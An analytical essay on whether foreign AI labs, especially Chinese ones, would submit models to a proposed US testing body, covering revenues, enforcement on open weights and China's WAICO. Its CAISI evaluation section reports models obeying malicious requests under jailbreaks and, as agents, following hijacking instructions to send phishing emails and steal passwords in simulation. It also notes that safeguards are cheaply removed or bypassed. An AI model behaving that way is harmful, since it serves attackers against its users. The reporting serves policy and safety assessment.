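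MiniMax doesn't report American sales separately. Its accounts have one line for mainland China and one for the rest of the world, where it serves customers in more than 200 countries and regions. The accounts still give a rough upper limit on V.

V is American revenue minus the cost of serving American customers. It excludes research spending, which was $297 million in the first half of 2026, because MiniMax would do the same research whether or not it sold in America. The company's overall loss of $358 million in that period therefore doesn't make V negative. Its gross profit was about 18% of revenue, so if foreign sales were as profitable as domestic ones, it made $12.7 million on foreign sales of $70.8 million. Even if every foreign customer were American, V would be about $25 million a year.

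That suggests the American market is worth little now, but MiniMax's total revenue nearly quadrupled in a year. A lab growing that fast would also count the profits it expects in 2028 or 2030, which could be many times larger. Investors in a company losing this much money are paying for future markets, and the United States is an obvious one.

Zhipu, a Beijing lab whose legal name is now Z.AI, discloses less about where its revenue comes from. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of 954 million yuan, about $142 million, and a loss of 2.07 billion yuan. The announcement divides revenue by whether customers run the models on Zhipu's cloud or on their own machines, and gives no regional figures. A Reuters report in The Standard, *China's Zhipu posts 132 percent rise in annual revenue on AI boom*, describes China as Zhipu's primary market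 and Southeast Asia as a focus of its expansion.

By March 2026 Zhipu had more than 242,000 paying developers in 196 countries, according to a summary of its results call by Dolphin Research, an investment research firm. We can tell little from the number of countries about where the revenue comes from. According to the same summary, Zhipu had begun looking for foreign hosting companies to sell its closed models and share the revenue from each use. An American testing requirement could easily stop such sales in the United States, because the customer needs the host, which must obey American law. If Zhipu relied on these sales, approval would be much more valuable to it.

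Moonshot and DeepSeek are unlisted startups, so they don't have to publish even the two-line split that MiniMax gives. Alibaba is listed, but shopping and cloud computing in China dominate its accounts, and the American profit from its Qwen models would be a tiny part of the total. The decision's effect on the rest of Alibaba's business, including its standing with Beijing, would matter more.

American companies do use Chinese models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, an opinion article (MacCarthy, 2026), lists the search company Perplexity, the coding application Cursor, the delivery firm DoorDash, the legal services firm Harvey and Airbnb, which reportedly uses Qwen for a customer service application. The article also cites the analyst Paul Kedrosky's figure that Chinese open models account for more than a third of enterprise use on OpenRouter. OpenRouter lets developers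 switch between many models, so its customers are probably more willing than most to try a cheap Chinese one.

Heavy use doesn't necessarily mean a large V. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers usually pays the Chinese lab nothing. An American hosting company that runs the model and charges customers for it often pays the lab nothing either. DeepSeek could be very popular in the United States and still have little American profit to protect.

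### What they would keep without approval, and their chance of passing

The United States does not currently require foreign labs to pass a safety test to sell their models there, so a lab loses no sales by not submitting its models. L is therefore 1 for every foreign lab, and the left side of the rule is zero. This would still be true in the voluntary first stage of Hassabis's plan. A Chinese lab might submit its models at that stage to prepare for the compulsory stage, or for prestige, but not to protect its current sales.

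The government has so far moved away from testing the Chinese models that Americans use most. On 4 August officials told the leading American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be subject to testing under the new framework, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Around the same time, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it completed its own process. A Chinese lab would therefore have reason to doubt that the compulsory stage was coming soon.

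Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, says on the South African technology news site TechCentral, "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." He points to international bodies in banking and finance that worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

If Washington made approval compulsory, L would depend on how a lab sells its models. L would be low for MiniMax's consumer apps, because they reach phones through Apple's and Google's app stores, and both companies would remove an app if the law required it. A programmer who pays for access to a model over the internet has more ways around a ban. China, for example, has approved no American models, and American labs officially refuse Chinese users, but MacCarthy describes American models as popular among Chinese researchers, who reach them through intermediaries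 abroad. American banks and hospitals would be more careful than Chinese researchers to follow the rules, so large corporate customers would probably leave while small developers found ways around the ban.

A market-access condition is hard to enforce on copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. But a lab earns little from those copies, and without approval it could still lose the paying American business around them.

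The chance of passing, q, is even harder to judge, since nobody has published a pass mark. In its results announcement, Zhipu reports that its model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of hacking skill, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The score is a selling point for customers who want to find flaws in their own software, but it is also evidence of the ability that the Standards Body would be looking for. If the model has open weights, its users can strip out the safeguards. Zhipu restricts its most sensitive cyber functions to verified researchers and institutions, which could help it pass, but only for the versions it runs itself.

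A Chinese lab would also have to consider whether the examiners would treat it fairly. It couldn't check a failing grade for itself, because the tests are held out and change every quarter. An American lab couldn't either, but it has political connections it could use to complain about the result.

### Delay, exposure and displeasure at home

Delay is the easiest part of C to estimate. Zhipu released six versions of its main model in about 11 months, roughly one every two months, so a review lasting the full 30 days that Hassabis allows could take up half the time before the next version. Waiting time has also been hard to predict. Axios reports that GPT-5.6 reached the public in the second week of July, about two weeks after its restricted launch, following negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

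A foreign lab could launch at home on time and delay only its American release. It would then lose only American sales during the delay, but this would largely defeat the purpose of testing before release, because a dangerous open-weight model would be on the internet before the examiners finished.

The risk to a lab depends on what it has to hand over. American developers may give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards, and such a version is a more capable hacking tool than any model the lab sells. Hassabis proposes no protection for trade secrets in his essay. The board would include industry representatives, so a Chinese lab would be showing its unreleased work to a rival government and to a body that its closest competitors help govern.

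A lab could protect its model's parameters by letting examiners only question the model on the lab's own servers, but the answers could still help a competitor copy it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, accused Moonshot in July of distilling an American model, which means training a new model on its outputs to recreate some of its abilities. American testers could use the same technique on Moonshot's models. The risk is limited because copying a model well takes many more answers than a hacking test would produce, and a contract could cap the number of questions. The lab would still have to trust the American body to keep the answers away from its members.

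A Chinese lab may need its government's permission to submit a model. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids Chinese companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement agencies without official permission. It is unclear whether the Standards Body would count as such an agency. A private laboratory that issues advisory scores probably wouldn't. But the Treasury's version of the plan would put the body under the SEC, which has statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations such as FINRA and oversee them. The more closely the body resembled FINRA, with rules that the SEC enforces, the easier it would be for Beijing to treat it as law enforcement. Chinese companies and the SEC have long clashed over whether American inspectors may see Chinese audit papers.

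China also requires licences to export certain technologies. In 2020, when Washington was trying to force a sale of TikTok, Beijing added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to the list. It could do the same for the parameters of frontier models. A lab would then need permission to submit them for American testing, so it could no longer treat C in the rule as a cost to weigh against American profits.

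Even without a formal ban, a lab would want to know how officials at home felt about American testing. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that would allow American surveillance. He also describes a move towards requiring China's most capable models to be closed, partly because officials fear that the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks. Giving an American agency early access to a model that is good at hacking would therefore be a serious political risk. Zhipu, for example, still sells to Chinese public institutions that want models they can run on their own premises and on Chinese chips, and it could lose those contracts over a test that helped it sell to a few American startups.

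MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad, so it has more reason to take the benefits of American approval seriously. But its sales are growing faster in mainland China than abroad. If that continues, foreign sales will become a smaller share of its business, and it will have more to lose by displeasing Beijing.

### Washington's other reasons to exclude Chinese models

A Chinese lab might pass the test and still be shut out of the American market. The Defense Department and other agencies already ban Chinese models from government systems. MacCarthy reports that by July 2026 two House committees were investigating the security risks of Chinese models, some state attorneys general wanted Congress to ban the models from all government devices, and the State Department had told its embassies to publicise their dangers. The industry analyst Paul Triolo saw several possible legal grounds for an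 executive order, including federal procurement, supply-chain security and the president's emergency economic powers.

Passing a biology test wouldn't answer most of these objections. An official who worries that a Chinese supplier must obey Beijing will worry just as much after the model passes. Some restrictions may also have a commercial motive. MacCarthy compares them with the high tariffs that keep cheap Chinese electric cars out of the United States, and those tariffs don't depend on how safe the cars are.

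Besides the accusation of copying, Moonshot faces a claim by Kratsios that it illegally acquired Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. The number of chips was unclear, though Bloomberg had separately reported that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips. A safety test could not clear Moonshot of either charge, and it might turn up evidence of copying. Models sometimes show traces of the model they learned from, for example by giving a rival's name when a user asks who made them, and Moonshot would be inviting the government that accuses it to look for those traces. According to The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helped design the proposed testing body, is among the senior officials who have repeated the charge that Chinese models violate American rules.

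Zhipu has had a similar experience with the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. In January 2025 the department put Zhipu on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to it. Foreign labs also face private lawsuits, which a safety certificate would not prevent. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in an American court for copyright infringement.

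To add these risks to the rule, let r be the chance that approval, once granted, opens the market, and suppose that a lab shut out for other reasons earns what it would have earned without submitting. The expected gain becomes q × r × (1 − L)V. In the first example, where L was 0.1 and the gain was 63, the lab now submits only if r is above about 0.48. Even a lab with a lot to gain would therefore stay away if it thought Washington was more likely than not to exclude it anyway. The lab with L at 0.6 already stayed away, and any doubt that approval would open the market gives it another reason to do so.

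Threats against Chinese models can also strengthen the incentive, but only if passing the test removes the threat. If Congress barred American companies from using Chinese models that had failed or skipped the test, L would fall towards zero and approval would be worth nearly the whole market. A ban on all Chinese models, regardless of their results, would make approval worthless. MacCarthy argues for the conditional approach. Under his proposal, a neutral technical body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, authorised auditors would certify models against them, and Chinese models that passed could compete in the United States. He presents this as the alternative to a ban he otherwise expects.

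His plan would require American politicians to drop some of their other objections to Chinese models, or at least to state which ones a certificate would settle. American labs have reason to want the same promise. TechCentral points out that the Standards Body would leave the government's export-control powers intact, so officials could still act against a model that had passed. That is a marginal risk to an American lab's business, but a Chinese lab would have to assume from the start that officials might use their other powers against it.

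### Prestige and customers in other countries

A lab with no American profits to protect might still submit its models for the prestige. Hassabis writes that the Frontier Lab designation would carry "significant prestige" and would be open to any organisation whose models met the benchmarks. That prestige could be worth money to companies that depend on investors. On 13 July, the day before he published his essay, Zhipu sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion, about 28 times its revenue in the previous six months. Those investors are betting that Zhipu will stay near the front of the field, and official American recognition would support that view.

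But Zhipu raised the money without any such recognition. Its results announcement cites its scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a public ranking of models, and its place at the top of OpenRouter's usage table. Chinese labs can already prove themselves on respected, mostly American rankings, none of which requires early access to a model.

The designation depends only on benchmark scores, so a lab could also earn the prestige without the voluntary safety review, by releasing a very capable model and letting others measure it. The Standards Body could prevent this by reserving the designation for labs that take part in both the benchmarking and the review, but its list of frontier models would then omit some of the world's strongest models.

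Customers outside the United States might give a foreign lab a stronger reason to submit. A bank in Jakarta or a hospital group in São Paulo may like the price of a Chinese model but lack the staff to judge whether it is safe. American approval could help the purchasing manager justify the choice to the board. That approval would be especially persuasive coming from a government that was warning other countries against Chinese models, and it would make it hard for Washington to keep calling the approved model dangerous.

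Zhipu gives some support to this argument in its results announcement, where it says that enterprise customers rely on outside confirmation of its security work when deciding whether to use its models in production. If B is the extra yearly profit that approval would bring in other countries, the lab now submits if q((1 − L)V + B) is greater than C. The lab with L at 0.6 was only 2 short of submitting, so a B of about 3 would change its decision. For MiniMax, which sells well beyond the United States, B could well be larger than the American profit at stake.

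But the confirmation may not have to be American. Zhipu gets it from Chinese vulnerability databases, domestic security firms, and the software makers who fix the flaws its model finds. By mid-2026 it had reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including operating systems and browser engines. A foreign software maker that fixes one of these flaws confirms the model's skill without testing the model. These confirmations are good evidence that the model can find flaws, but an independent test would add stronger evidence that it is safe to deploy.

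American approval might also fail to address a corporate buyer's main concerns. A bank usually worries less about weapons and hacking tests than about whether its customers' data will reach China, whether the model will make expensive mistakes, and whether the supplier will still be there next year. The United States has recently hurt its own labs on the last point. MacCarthy argues that after the June shutdown it will be hard to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models, because American ones "might vanish overnight". Customers who keep a Chinese model in case Washington cuts off American ones have little reason to insist that it have American approval.

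### European labs

A European lab would face the same test with far less political risk. Mistral, a French company, is Europe's best-known developer of language models. Its government doesn't treat American testers as an enemy service, and Washington's campaign against Chinese models doesn't apply to Mistral, so r would be close to 1. If Mistral had a frontier model and substantial American sales, the rule would favour submitting the model.

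It may have neither. Mistral is private and, like Moonshot and DeepSeek, does not have to publish its revenue by region. A model below the Standards Body's threshold is exempt, so L is 1 in the rule. A European lab just below the threshold could sell in the United States without approval, and would have some reason to stay below it until its models were good enough to make the review worthwhile.

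The main risk for Mistral would be to its reputation for independence. Some European companies and governments choose it because they don't want to rely on American suppliers, and they might ask why an American body, possibly working with the NSA, saw the model before they did. Mistral could ease that concern by hosting the tests in France or inviting a European institute to take part. But it would also gain more from the designation than a Chinese lab would. Investors and customers often ask whether Europe has a frontier lab, and having a model designated Frontier-class would settle that question in Mistral's favour without much risk of offending anyone at home.

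### Labs elsewhere

Labs in Canada, Japan or South Korea face a choice closer to Mistral's than to MiniMax's, because their countries are U.S. allies and their governments have little reason to forbid a test. Most of these labs would first have to build a model that reached the threshold.

Gulf states that want their own frontier labs need advanced American chips to train models, and the Commerce Department decides whether Nvidia may sell them those chips. The department could make testing a condition of the export licence, which would give a lab in Abu Dhabi a strong reason to submit its models even if it never planned to sell anything in the United States. Hassabis doesn't propose this condition, but Amodei's coalition would share chips among states with compatible testing rules.

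Washington could in principle make China the same offer by relaxing its chip controls for labs that submit to testing. Moonshot, which relies on Nvidia hardware, might find that more attractive than access to American customers. Zhipu would need American chips less than it once did. The company says it now runs its models at scale on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, although running a finished model is less demanding than training a new one.

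## Can open-weight models be tested or kept out without their makers' consent?

A lab can control who examines its model only while the model stays on its own servers. Once the lab publishes the model's parameters, or weights, CAISI can download them and run any tests it likes without asking. But everyone else can download them at the same time, which makes it very hard for Washington to act on what it finds. The results come too late to influence the release, and no one can recall the copies if the results are bad.

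### How a Chinese model reaches an American app

Moonshot's Kimi models show how Chinese open-weight models can reach the United States. The company launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 as a service on its own servers and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the file would be about 2.8 terabytes, small enough for an ordinary hard drive. It doesn't go through customs to enter the United States, and American law can't stop a company in China from uploading it.

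Developers usually post open models on Hugging Face, an American model-sharing site, and Congress could regulate what the site carries. MacCarthy would enforce his certification plan by requiring Hugging Face, GitHub and cloud providers to make sure a foreign open model had passed before hosting it. That would stop most casual downloads of a new model. But Moonshot could still post the file on a Chinese site, and anyone who already had a copy could pass it on.

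Running K3 is much harder than storing it. At one byte per parameter, the model's weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, so most companies would pay a host to run it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any firm with servers can offer this service, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks.

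A rule would probably work best on these hosts, because the large American ones are few and advertise which models they sell. It would work less well on a company that rents bare servers and loads the model itself, because the cloud provider would have to inspect its customers' machines to find out. In November the Commerce Department ordered overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Knowing who rents the chips helps, but it doesn't reveal which model they run.

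The model is hardest to trace once it is inside a product. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) recounts how Anysphere, which makes the coding application Cursor, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot release. Further training changes the parameters, so a check that compared the new file with Moonshot's original would find no match. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, compares the problem with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. That equipment was easier to trace because inspectors could find the radios on towers.

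A rule for business users would therefore depend on companies knowing which models they run and admitting it. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. The Chinese Embassy responded that Beijing opposes politicising trade and technology and would protect Chinese businesses' lawful rights.

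The government has the most control over what it buys. A Department of Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek off federal civilian systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the House report recommends extending the ban to all Chinese models, to federal contract work and to sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation before agencies buy, according to NIST. Yet in September Reuters found a federal website using an Alibaba model to help visitors search proposed regulations, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Administration Weighs 'Name And Shame' Plan For US Firms*.

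None of these rules would stop a criminal from using an open-weight model. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House report cites public accounts that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An attacker can run an open model on servers in almost any country, including those with no testing rule. A market-access condition could protect American customers from badly made models, but it would do very little to stop attackers from using capable models against American networks.

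### What CAISI found in the Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were much larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. As agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the DeepSeek models were 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails or stole passwords in the simulation.

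Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the study as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI "dominates". CAISI had also counted how often each model repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which is reasonable for an American agency to measure but unrelated to whether a model can help build a weapon. A foreign official who read the announcement might well doubt that CAISI would publish a result that embarrassed an American company.

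In 2025 CAISI claimed that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. It has since published at least one result that favored a Chinese model. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) found that the model was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks.

The V4 Pro evaluation also explains how CAISI turns many test scores into one measure of ability. The method comes from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

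p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

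In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro had matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science exam, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. Overfitting to public tests could explain the wider gap on PortBench, but so could the difference in the skills tested. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. But DeepSeek can't check a private test, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only a sample of the tasks.

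Chinese models have been catching up in hacking. In December 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the tasks on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that by the following summer, Zhipu's new model was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had been released four months earlier. UK AISI reached the same conclusion on short tasks, estimating that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

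These estimates depend on which hacking skill the testers measure. ExploitBench measures how well a model can build working attacks on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. Yet Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that the security firm Semgrep had found GLM-5.2 roughly level with Mythos at spotting vulnerabilities. Both results could be right, since finding a flaw is usually easier than building a reliable attack on it.

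CAISI compared safeguards under less equal conditions. It tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Zhipu's commercial service might add, while the American models had their filters on. CAISI acknowledges that Zhipu's service might have scored differently, though the test without filters is the relevant one for an American company that hosts the model itself. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack.

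CAISI left the model's built-in refusals in place, but a user with the weights can remove them. The House committees estimated the cost of doing this to Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, at a few thousand dollars of computing. This makes it hard to set one pass mark for both open-weight and closed models. A closed model with dangerous abilities could pass because its safeguards are good. Examiners would have to assume that somebody will remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so they could judge it only on its abilities. A strict standard would therefore fail every sufficiently capable open-weight model, regardless of the country it came from.

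Testers had a short period to examine Kimi K3 before its weights were due. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing them. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and they had no power to delay the release if they had found something alarming. But when a lab launches its service before publishing the weights, testers have time to issue a warning.

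CAISI assessed Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier, and that simple tricks usually got past its safeguards. Fasano and her colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but CAISI's assessment supports their view that the model is unusually strong.

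### Why the government left open-weight models out

The White House had already exempted Chinese open-weight models from its new testing framework when GLM-5.3 appeared. The exemption reportedly covers American open-weight models too (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). It applies only to the voluntary review before release, and CAISI still tests Chinese models after release, as it did with GLM-5.3.

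The White House had no immediate comment on the decision, so its reasons have to be inferred. At a conference in Las Vegas, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the framework should be flexible and that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which he said had a "tremendous role". The Straits Times reports that some officials had considered restricting open-weight models and that technology companies had objected. Trump was also due to meet Xi Jinping in Washington less than two months later, which may have made the administration less willing to start a dispute over Chinese models. There was also a practical reason, since a voluntary review depends on developers submitting their models and Moonshot had little reason to do so.

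Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that open-weight models help AI develop over the long term and improve its security. Defenders can run such a model privately on their own code, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 could help them. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026) that Microsoft, Nvidia, Dell, IBM, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face were among 25 organisations that signed a letter against premature restrictions. Several signatories also have a commercial interest because they sell the chips, servers or hosting that open models need. Google, xAI and Anthropic did not sign.

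Dario Amodei wanted compulsory reviews of both open and closed models, so the exemption was a defeat for him. Anthropic would benefit commercially from a rule that slowed its cheaper rivals, but the safety objection is serious because the exemption covers models whose safeguards any user can remove and which their developers can't withdraw. According to 聯合新聞網's *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用*, a Taiwanese news report, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained instead that officials had explained the framework to a few companies and hidden it from the public.

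### Who pays for an exemption, and who pays for a mandate

The exemption puts American developers of closed models at some disadvantage. OpenAI held back the full release of GPT-5.6 for about two weeks, while Zhipu can publish a new model whenever it likes. The disadvantage is modest for now, since the review is optional and testers still place the best Chinese models some months behind. It would grow if Washington made the review compulsory and kept the exemption. An American lab could then avoid a delay by publishing its weights, so the rule would reward the kind of release that is hardest to reverse. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to publish the weights of their best models, because they make money by selling access to them.

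If the government instead required open models to pass, much of the burden would fall on American users. Uren reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60% of American requests on OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). Chinese models took the top three places on the service in October. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of American business, and the figures leave out every company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers. The House committees concede that much of this use is hard to track.

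The companies they questioned use Chinese models in different ways. Airbnb uses Qwen but told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families and sends some internal tasks to Kimi. It treats the models' output as untrusted and checks the files for tampering. Anysphere relies more heavily on Chinese work, since its main coding model began as a Moonshot model. Some Chinese releases are much less popular than others: a month after launch, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

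According to the House report, American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. That figure overstates what most users would lose, because it doesn't compare models of equal ability. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive for the same work. Many businesses could probably switch to a small American model without a much larger bill. They would find it harder to replace the freedom to alter the model. Anysphere could not have built its coding model in the same way from a closed one, because it would not have had the parameters.

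A good American open-weight model would make a mandate much less painful. The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting American labs from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the labs would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

Just Security published a proposal for a single testing standard that would cover every model, open or closed, American or foreign. NIST could write the standard under its existing powers but couldn't make it binding. According to the proposal, no Chinese model would come close to passing. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 cast some doubt on that, since none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. The standard would also measure "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", and a Chinese lab could hardly improve its score on that measure without getting into trouble at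 home.

### If Chinese labs stop giving their best models away

Chinese labs have had good commercial reasons to publish their weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it launched K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights are public, other companies can serve the customers that Moonshot can't. American chip controls may therefore have encouraged open releases by limiting Chinese labs' computing capacity, and Washington now finds those releases hard to restrict.

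But open releases do little to reduce the labs' heavy losses, and there are signs of a shift away from open release. Zhipu is looking for foreign hosts for its closed models. According to the House committees, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. The more labs charge for access in the United States, the more revenue they would lose by failing or refusing a compulsory test.

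The older open models would remain in circulation. A company that needs a model to sort customer complaints could keep using one for years, and so could a criminal attacking networks whose owners don't install updates. Programmers and other demanding customers would want something newer, so Washington's influence over them would grow with each new model released without open weights.

Closed releases would also make testing harder. CAISI could no longer download the weights and would have to buy access like any other customer. The lab could cut off CAISI's account or change the model after the test. CAISI would need the developer's cooperation, and probably Beijing's permission, to examine a closed Chinese model as thoroughly as it examined GLM-5.2.

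## What does China propose instead, and why?

On 16 July 2026, two days after Hassabis published his essay, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in Shanghai. China had proposed it a year earlier as a place for governments to cooperate on AI and its rules. Its members are states, and its main work is getting AI to countries that have little of it. No official description of WAICO mentions testing models, so a Chinese lab that turned down an American test couldn't get a rival certificate from WAICO.

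### From a statement of principles to a treaty

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on chip exports to China. The initiative, a short statement of principles, opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and govern AI, and supported UN talks about an international institution. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis from a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, traces WAICO to two of the initiative's principles. One was respect for each state's sovereignty over how it uses AI. The other was that AI should be a global public good, developed under the UN so that poorer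 countries benefit too.

The initiative also called for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". Hassabis's plan is similar, since it reserves the full review for the most capable models. China had therefore accepted the principle of risk-based testing nearly three years before his essay. But the initiative didn't specify who should run the tests, and its emphasis on sovereignty suggests that each government would examine its own labs' models.

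Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The conference drew more than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions (Fudan University, 2026), and its organisers released a Global AI Governance Action Plan there.

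The action plan repeated the call for risk testing. It called for technical standards to be developed through existing bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where each country's standards institute has one vote. The United States is a member of ISO but has no special status in it. A Chinese official could therefore favour a shared testing standard but see no reason for an American organisation to write the first draft.

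China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) did not win formal approval in 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Xi raised it at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea that November. On 17 June 2026, the State Council Information Office, the government's press office, held a press conference on a white paper called *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported from the event that China was speeding up the founding of WAICO. China "welcomes all parties to join", according to a Xinhua report of the same day in Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

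That invitation probably wasn't a reply to the Americans, although Altman pitched his US-led forum to the G7 leaders in the same month. The white paper dealt with global governance in general, and Ma had already offered open membership in 2025. The invitation can't have been a reply to Hassabis, whose essay came out four weeks later.

### Who founded it

Press reports put the number of founders between 28 and 38, mostly because outlets counted in different ways and on different dates. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 29 signatories on 16 July. The Russian news agency Tatar-inform (2026) lists them as Russia, China and 27 other states, so the 29 include China. A report of "Russia and 28 others" has the same total. The Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az (2026), relaying the Brussels outlet Rapporteur, wrote in October that 28 countries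 had joined China's organisation, which is correct for the ceremony if China is excluded.

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that another eight countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November the foreign ministry was referring to 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). The ministry evidently counts later signatories as founders too, since 29 countries founded WAICO at the ceremony.

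Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and none belongs to the G7 or the European Union. SESEC cites a Chinese institute's estimate that the first 37 have nearly half of the world's population, but their populations add up to about two-fifths. China accounts for more than 40% of that total.

### What WAICO can do

The founding agreement creates a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Any state may join. The Council can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, and it can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. China is the agreement's depositary, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026). A depositary keeps the original agreement and receives other states' notices of ratification. The role is clerical and gives China no extra vote.

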